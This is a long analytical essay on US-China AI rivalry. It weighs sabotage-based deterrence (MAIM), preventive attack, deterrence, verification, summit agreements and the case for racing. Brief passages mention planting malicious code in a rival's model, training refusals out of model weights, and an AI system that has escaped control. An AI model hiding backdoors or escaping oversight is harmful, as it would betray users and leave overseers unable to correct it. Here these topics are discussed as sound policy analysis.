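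Delaney replies that vague threats can deter. Russian pilots, for example, are more careful because they don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down. Delaney adds that China could show where its limits are by starting with small attacks and escalating.

The second reply conflicts with the idea that China would keep its sabotage secret. An attack that looks like an equipment fault avoids retaliation, but the victim won't know it is being warned to stop. To send a message, China would have to let American officials know it was responsible and then face their response. In the NATO example, both sides can also see when a plane has crossed a border, whereas a government might not know that its latest model had alarmed Beijing.

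The attacker would also have trouble judging its rival's progress. China can see large data centres from space, and Delaney expects its spies to follow technical work inside American laboratories. China might still miss a better algorithm that greatly increased what existing chips could do. Delaney thinks such a jump would be surprising, because progress has been fairly steady. But the best unreleased models are already hard for outsiders to judge. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states are so unsure how far their rivals have got.

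Defenders of MAIM want governments to let rivals see more of what happens in their data centres. That would make mistaken attacks less likely, but it would also help an attacker choose targets. Governments that distrust each other enough to threaten sabotage may not agree to it.

### Scattered and hardened computing

A country that expected sabotage could spread its AI work over many sites or move it underground. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay critical of MAIM, argues that an attacker would face hundreds of targets and have only unreliable intelligence about them.

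How much an attacker has to destroy depends on its goal. In May 2025, China would have had to destroy about four-fifths of American computing power to bring it down to China's own level. Delaying one project is easier. If a training run needs six months and an attack at the start destroys half of its chips, the run takes a year. But the company could shorten the delay by using chips that normally serve its customers.

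Destroying a data centre after training has finished would not get rid of the model, because its owner could keep copies elsewhere. The attacker would then have to destroy the chips needed to run them, or keep attacking.

Delaney acknowledges that computing is still very centralised, and that protecting it could slow the leader down enough for China to catch up. Delaney adds that China might hide malicious code in an American model, or claim to have done so. A company could keep selling a chatbot despite such a claim, but a general would be reluctant to trust the same model with weapons or military plans. Doubt about a model might therefore do most harm to the military uses that could produce a decisive advantage, and China could spread it without destroying anything.

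### Would sabotage lead to war?

Past strikes on nuclear sites hit countries that had no nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have them, and nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars. Delaney warns that an attack on AI infrastructure may seem more hostile than the attacker intended, because the data centres and power lines also support the economy and the armed forces.

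Supporters of MAIM reply that an attacker would begin with mild measures, leaving time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile. Cyberattacks between rivals are already common, but missile strikes on civilian companies would break strong norms. Those norms could change quickly. Delaney notes that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. A war over Taiwan would also make attacks on data centres seem less extraordinary.

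Starting small makes an immediate war less likely, but it can lead both sides to escalate. Each may expect that one more step will make the other give way, as in Fearon's auction. The American leader would also be under pressure not to look weak.

Delaney thinks whether MAIM would be desirable, as opposed to likely, depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, whether a slowdown would give researchers time to learn to control superintelligence, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to be fatal might accept some risk of war to gain time, while someone who thinks control will be easy would see little reason to.

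### RAND's framework for preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion. Delaney's 42% does not directly contradict this, because he counts a successful cyber campaign and the RAND estimate is of war.

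Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in the later version:

- the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- what they would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the four factors interact. Suppose a state counts being at the mercy of a hostile rival as a loss of 100. The benefit of attacking is 100 multiplied by the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage, the chance that it would use that advantage against the state, and the share of the danger that an attack would remove.

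| Situation | Rival gains the advantage | Rival uses it | Danger removed | Benefit | Cost | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders are unsure about AGI | 50% | 50% | 40% | 10 | 20 | No |
| They become convinced of its power | 90% | 50% | 40% | 18 | 20 | No |
| They also think conflict is inevitable | 90% | 90% | 40% | 32 | 20 | Yes |
| The rival scatters its data centres | 90% | 90% | 20% | 16 | 20 | No |
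| Leaders are unsure, but have a cheap covert option | 50% | 50% | 10% | 2.5 | 2 | Yes |

In these examples, a strong belief in AGI is not enough to justify an attack in which the attacker could lose a lot, unless leaders also expect the rival to be hostile. But even leaders who doubt AGI might try sabotage if they had little to lose. This makes small covert attacks much more likely than open ones.

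According to the passages that Clark quotes, the danger of an attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. They would also have to believe that they could use force without starting a general war. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, states will think they have time to catch up, and the danger will be lower.

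Both versions of the RAND study judge that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. Most writing on MAIM concentrates on the opposite case, in which China attacks an American project that has not yet succeeded. A country that already had AGI would have better evidence of how powerful AGI is, and might hope to use it to make an attack easier and safer. A country without AGI would have to act on forecasts, against a rival that could be about to become much stronger.

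On this reasoning, the United States might be the more likely attacker. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The recommendation is not evidence of a plan to attack, and CNAS also advises preparing to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first. But Chinese officials who read the study would have reason to protect their data centres.

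American restraint during the atomic monopoly offers little reassurance here, because the United States had too few bombs to disarm the Soviet Union.

### Can a state deter attacks on its AI?

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller sorts the ways to discourage preventive attacks into three types. A state can protect its AI so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals a future they would prefer to war.

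Protection works whether or not the attacker believes the defender's threats, but the defender has to pay for it in advance. It also has to cover many weak points, including chip factories, power lines, software and staff, because an attacker can choose whichever the defender neglected. In the United States, private companies own most of these assets and may resist security measures that slow them down. Protection deters best when an attacker has a lot to lose by trying. As Mueller points out, an attacker who risks almost nothing may as well try even if success is very unlikely.

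Retaliation can be cheaper, because the United States already pays for armed forces designed to deter China. But Mueller thinks that a threat to damage the attacker's AI in return might not deter an attack. A country that is losing the race could be happy to accept damage to its own AI in exchange for damage to its rival's more advanced one. The victim would have to threaten greater harm, and the attacker might doubt that the victim would risk a war over a damaged data centre.

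The victim would also have to know whom to punish. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but the source of a cyberattack or a fire might stay uncertain for months. Suppose a missile strike would be worth 50 to the attacker, but the victim would certainly identify the attacker and impose losses of 100, leaving it 50 worse off. If covert sabotage were worth only 15 but carried a 10% chance of the same punishment, the attacker would gain 5 on average. If better investigators raised the chance of discovery to 20%, it would lose 5 on average. Mueller regards the ability to trace attacks as plainly desirable, partly because it doesn't threaten anyone.

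Some advice on deterrence contradicts MAIM. Mueller mentions that a state could make its threat of retaliation more believable by placing likely targets near civilians, since attacking them would be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and his colleagues want AI infrastructure far from cities so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. The RAND study's advice to scatter and harden data centres also conflicts with MAIM, which depends on leaving them exposed enough to sabotage to reassure rivals.

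Mueller sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI than in other disputes, unless leaders start to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. Wars between states are rare, even though hostility between them is common. He worries more about small attacks, which seem to take few resources and be easy to hide but can grow into larger conflicts.

### Do leaders believe in a decisive advantage?

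Beliefs about AGI affect almost every number in these estimates. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Because the participants were playing a game, their choices are better evidence of how such a belief might influence an official's advice than of what a president would do.

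American leaders talk as if AI were a contest with one winner. In September 2026 President Trump insisted that the United States was leading China and "all others", and would continue to. Rendall and colleagues also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who wrote that August about the importance of actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American worries about AI in 2021 and 2022 mostly concerned misuse in general, and later narrowed to the fear that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages".

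This language shows that Americans care about being ahead, but many may expect a lead to bring only commercial success or ordinary military superiority. Companies also gain investment and lighter regulation from talk of a race. Mueller notes that companies have far more influence than the government over how people see AGI, and strong reasons to exaggerate its power. Chinese officials can't easily tell how much of this talk is salesmanship.

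Chinese views are more mixed. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim of China's AI community, as it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become so. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", though they fear that American racing could change this. China's emphasis on using AI in factories and public services fits their conclusion. But Chinese companies are building models nearly as capable as the best American ones, and the Chinese government could adopt a more ambitious goal without announcing it.

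Chinese leaders might also choose to let the United States reach AGI first. Mueller suggests that they might expect to copy it soon afterwards and put it to better use, or doubt that Washington could control an AGI developed by a private company. In either case, spying would be more useful than sabotage, which would damage the research that China hoped to copy.

The belief MAIM depends on currently seems stronger in Washington than in Beijing. That makes a Chinese attack on American AI unlikely in the near future, but it leaves China less protected from an American attack if Chinese AI pulls ahead. This could change quickly. Chinese military researchers already worry that American AI could find China's missiles, and that fear could lead to an attack even if Chinese leaders never took superintelligence seriously. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state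 would have to apply it to useful tasks at a reasonable cost. Leaders who accept this would have less reason to attack before they saw the results.

### Clashes caused by mistakes

AI can also bring two countries close to fighting when neither has gained an advantage. In September 2026, CNN reported that AI-generated intelligence about a Chinese ship had nearly led American forces to intercept it. If they had boarded a ship because of a mistake, China would have seen the boarding as a deliberate hostile act and might have sent warships to protect the next ship.

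Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose it watches 10,000 ships, only one of which is doing anything suspicious, and is right about each ship 99% of the time. It will probably flag the suspicious ship, but it will also flag about 100 innocent ones. An officer who sees only one of these alerts may think it is 99% certain to be right, when the true chance is about 1%.

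A person can check such an alert if there is time. Rendall and colleagues expect the danger to be greatest in a crisis, when officials must make quick decisions amid a flood of AI-generated information. They add that AI may miss things people grasp intuitively. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who suggests that AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy could also feed the system false information.

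Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence against the idea that wars start by accident. A mistaken interception would not be a war, since both governments would still have to decide what to do next. They could apologise, release the ship and punish nobody. But each would be warier of giving way if it already believed that the other was close to a decisive advantage, because doing so might seem to invite further demands.

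Intelligence agencies will probably use similar tools to watch foreign AI programmes, where mistakes are harder to correct. A boarding party can clear a wrongly suspected ship by searching it, but a government that receives a false report of a secret superintelligence project can't search every data centre in the other country. It may also think it has only weeks to act.

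## What could lower the pressure to race or strike?

A state has less reason to race, or to attack the leader, if it expects to stay safe and independent even after losing. Governments could try to create that expectation by protecting their weapons and data centres, binding themselves not to abuse a lead, or agreeing on limits that inspectors can check. Some American officials and researchers think it would be safer for the United States to win the race quickly.

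### Riding out an attack

In nuclear strategy, a force can "ride out" an attack if enough of it would survive to retaliate. Its owner then doesn't need to launch on warning. In the early 1950s, the American deterrent was mainly bombers on a few airfields, which a surprise attack might have destroyed. Missiles in silos and submarines later made it much safer to wait.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter its rivals' new military uses of AI. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

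Michael Mazarr of RAND makes a similar case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers because each side was sure to retaliate, and that deterrence by sabotage reverses this logic by basing peace on constant threats of a first strike. He wants resilience to cover the whole of society, including power grids, hospitals and the ability to keep working when computers fail. The same preparations would help against terrorists or an AI system that had escaped control, threats that Mazarr expects to cause trouble sooner than a bid for world domination.

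Protection takes money and time before anyone attacks. Suppose that spreading out its data centres slows a country's AI work by 10%, or 1.2 months a year, but cuts the delay from a successful attack or serious accident from six months to one. The precaution then saves time on average only if the chance of such an event is above 24% a year. A company that thinks the chance is 5% will resist it. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) is more hopeful about this trade-off, describing scenarios in which even a modest advantage in resilience compounds into a decisive competitive edge. These scenarios are not measurements, but they show why a country that suffers fewer setbacks might overtake one that moves faster between them.

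The strongest objection to protecting an AI project from sabotage is that the project can then produce the advantage its rivals fear. If China could no longer slow American AI by sabotage, it would have to accept the result or consider more violent action. American counters to Chinese weapons could also alarm Beijing, especially if they included better missile defences.

Rideout would therefore calm both sides only if both could also count on their nuclear forces surviving. The United States would have to tolerate Chinese submarines and mobile missiles that it could not destroy, which would be hard for a government that has long planned to limit the damage from a nuclear war. But Patell and Guest point out that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a war with the Soviet Union.

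### Binding a future winner

A rival might also relax if it believed the leading state would never use a decisive advantage against it. Any government can promise this, so Patell and Guest look for costly signals, which are actions that make the promise more believable because they require a sacrifice.

A simplified version of the model shows why most signals fail. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by dominating its rival later, but would lose 30 if the rival attacked now. The table gives the government's payoffs if its signal persuades the rival not to attack.

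| What the government does now | Payoff if it later dominates its rival | Payoff if it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a bare promise | 100 | 0 |
| Spends 20 on a gesture of goodwill | 80 | −20 |
| Puts up a bond of 20, which it loses if it breaks its word | 80 | 0 |
| Puts up a bond of 120 | −20 | 0 |

The gesture doesn't distinguish a peaceful government from an aggressive one, because both would make it. A peaceful government would pay 20 to avoid losing 30, leaving it 10 better off. An aggressive government has even more reason to pay, since it would end up with 80 instead of −30. Only the large bond of 120 changes what the aggressive government would do later, and even that would no longer be enough if AI raised the value of domination from 100 to 1,000.

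Governments usually rely on reputation to make their promises credible, but reputation is a weak guarantee here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and foreign governments could do little to punish a country that dominated them.

A more concrete bond would be to keep a large share of America's AI chips in a country outside US control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked its rivals. The United States might try to retake the chips by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rivals. Patell and Guest think Washington would be very unlikely to accept this arrangement today.

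They also consider "foreclosure guarantees," which would make domination impossible instead of expensive. For example, a missile might disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, or a weapon might fire only after detecting an enemy attack. The rival would have to be sure that the United States had no weapons without these limits. Both sides would also have reason to fool the sensors, the owner by faking an attack to unlock the weapon and the enemy by hiding a real one to keep it locked. A rule about where a weapon can go is easier to enforce than a rule about who attacked first.

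Guarantees about AI itself are even harder to make. Companies cannot yet make their models reliably refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away. A model that refused to help with an attack might still help build a successor that would, or invent something useful that an army could turn into a weapon. If engineers found a way to make the refusals permanent, they might also lose the ability to correct a model with bad goals, which could make loss of control more likely.

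Governments also change. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and no president can personally bind the next. Patell and Guest suggest that laws could slow a more aggressive successor. Congress could demand a say before any use of force and earlier notice of covert action, and it could limit the secrecy around weapons that AI helped to design. The wording would matter, because a first strike using AI could be over in hours and involve no soldiers. A war powers bill that failed in 2014 might not have covered such a strike, since it applied to combat operations by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week.

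All these measures are least convincing when a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Patell and Guest think partial reassurance may be enough for a less certain rival. In the earlier example, an attack made sense if the threat was more than 51% likely. A rival that is 90% sure the United States will gain the advantage, and 90% sure it would then use it, puts the danger at 81%. If new laws and bonds cut the rival's estimate that the United States would use the advantage to 50%, the danger falls to 45%, and the rival does better to wait. The promise also only has to last until the rival expects to catch up.

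Mazarr proposes a different pledge, that the United States and China will not attack each other's AI projects. It would mainly reassure whichever country was ahead, while restraint in using an advantage would reassure the one behind. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for such promises to solve the problem alone, and sees them as a base for further steps.

Mazarr is confident that modest steps can work because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, in some fields long before others, so that no country ever has a single chance to dominate the rest. If he is right, a broken promise would be dangerous but not fatal. If AI research done by AI produced a large jump within months, a pledge would do much less to reassure a country that had fallen behind. Mazarr concedes that a single clear threshold would change the situation.

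### Limits that both sides can check

Agreed limits don't require trust if each side can see what the other is doing. New START met this condition because long-range missiles and bombers are large, few in number and purely military. The United States and Russia exchanged data on their forces, and each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. But even the easiest kind of verification works only while both governments want it to. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

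AI offers inspectors less to count. The table sets out what they might have to check, from the easiest claim to the hardest.

| Claim | What would help to check it | What inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A country owns a certain number of advanced chips | Sales records and hardware audits | Smuggled chips |
| It has declared all its large data centres | Satellite images and power use | Work spread over many small sites |
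| It keeps training runs below an agreed size | Monitoring devices attached to the chips | Better algorithms that need less computing |
| A declared model can't help to disarm a rival | Tests by outsiders | Hidden abilities, or retraining after the test |
| No dangerous undeclared model exists | Tracking of nearly all large-scale computing | A secret project or a stolen copy |

The first two claims concern physical objects. A one-gigawatt data centre is hard to hide because it uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes. The later claims concern software. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to a tenth of the computing power that a dangerous model needs today. If better algorithms halve that need every year, the limit will stop working in a little over three years unless the two countries keep tightening it.

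In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because companies and armies use nearly identical systems, and both use them everywhere. To tell a military project from a civilian one, inspectors would have to look so closely that they might learn trade secrets and military weaknesses. This exposure is the main drawback of verification, and it could make a country easier to attack.

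Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" with common rules for military AI, such as separate hardware or built-in markers. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to markets. The rules would make AI weapons easier to recognise and count, but would be less useful against cyberattacks, because a military hacking unit could secretly use an unmarked civilian model.

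Inspections could reduce the pressure to race even if they were imperfect. In RAND's two-country game, a country gained from cheating only if it could hide it for about seven years, or about two years if AGI was close. Inspectors who could find a large secret data centre within a year would therefore remove most of the temptation to build one. But they would probably miss a breakthrough in algorithms if a laboratory ran them on declared chips. This is the most serious objection to agreed limits, because such a breakthrough could be worth more than the extra chips in a secret data centre.

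### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI, but they have begun to talk about it. Neither government's official summary of their May 2026 summit in Beijing explicitly mentioned their competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

When Xi visited Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* judged that there were no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

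The two governments describe even this agreement differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The American text sets up a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text sets up an "AI Dialogue". Yet the White House had said that both sides would use Trump's term, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). This difference is harmless, but a similar difference over what counts as an "incident" would be harmful.

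A reporting channel would be most useful for accidents. If AI-generated intelligence again led American forces to prepare to stop a Chinese ship, officers could call Beijing before boarding it. The channel would be much less useful for questions about a secret AI project, because the other side could lie.

On 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US-China dialogue on AI had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military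 AI* (2026).

Xi has sounded keener on limits on AI than Trump. In September he urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026), and they split the same way in November (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi's statements are weak evidence of what China would accept, because the country that is behind has the most to gain from slowing the race. China has not said whether it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

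The understanding about humans and military AI is broader than one from November 2024, in which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Daryl Kimball argues in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that this principle is necessary but not sufficient. It has no agreed definitions or means of enforcement. AI could also shape the decision without making it, by determining what information and which options a leader sees. A Chinese leader with six minutes to act on an AI system's warning would satisfy the rule even without time to question the warning.

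Kimball wants the nuclear powers to make a formal, and ideally binding, commitment to human control. He also suggests technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. He wants states to give up plans for immediate retaliation, which would give leaders more time to think. This last step might help most, but a government will take it only if it is confident its weapons would survive an attack.

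### Winning quickly

Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley think the United States should end the danger by getting far ahead. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in Lawfare, begins by declaring that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the case more urgently in "V. Parting Thoughts" of *Situational Awareness*: "Before the decade is out, we will have built superintelligence."

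Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, so he wants the United States and its democratic allies to have it first. He argues that a comfortable lead would also be safer than a close race, which would leave neither country time to make its systems safe. A country well ahead could slow down at the critical moment. It could then negotiate from strength, offering other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped trying to build superintelligence themselves.

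Events in September 2026 give this argument some support. ABC News reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, slowed their companies' AI development as a precaution. So companies that are ahead do sometimes give up part of their lead for safety. But Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". Public Chinese models are three to eight months behind, so American companies could not pause for long without losing their lead.

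In her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress toward AGI could be safer because it would shorten the uncertain years before it arrives, which she considers the most dangerous. She compares them to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI arrived, governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a rival might read their next move. The two sides would be less likely to misunderstand each other if their systems made similar forecasts.

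Kreps's argument depends on governments and companies revealing enough for others to follow their progress, for example by publishing test results and the size of their training runs. She accepts that a state might gain by hiding its work while its rival was open. Supporters of a decisive lead usually want more secrecy, so her argument fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's, even though both favour speed.

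Whether a shorter race is safer depends on how much the extra speed raises the yearly risk of war. Suppose a slow race lasts ten years, with a 1% chance of war each year, or about 10% overall. A three-year race with a 3% yearly chance would be slightly safer, at about 9% overall. With a 4% yearly chance, it would be more dangerous, at almost 12%.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed adds a lot of danger. In the same collection, he points out that AI companies used to hold a finished model back for months, but by 2025 were often giving outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written into their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did. Brundage sees this as evidence that companies are already cutting corners, although he accepts that better testing methods partly explain the shorter testing periods.

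Clarity about an American advantage can also make war more likely, because doubt about that advantage would help hold China back from starting one. This risk is the main weakness of trying to win quickly, which works only if the other side stands by while it loses.

A sprint would also leave less time for the alternatives. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that chips able to enforce limits on AI may take several years to develop. If the race ended before they were ready, the loser would have to rely on the winner's promises.
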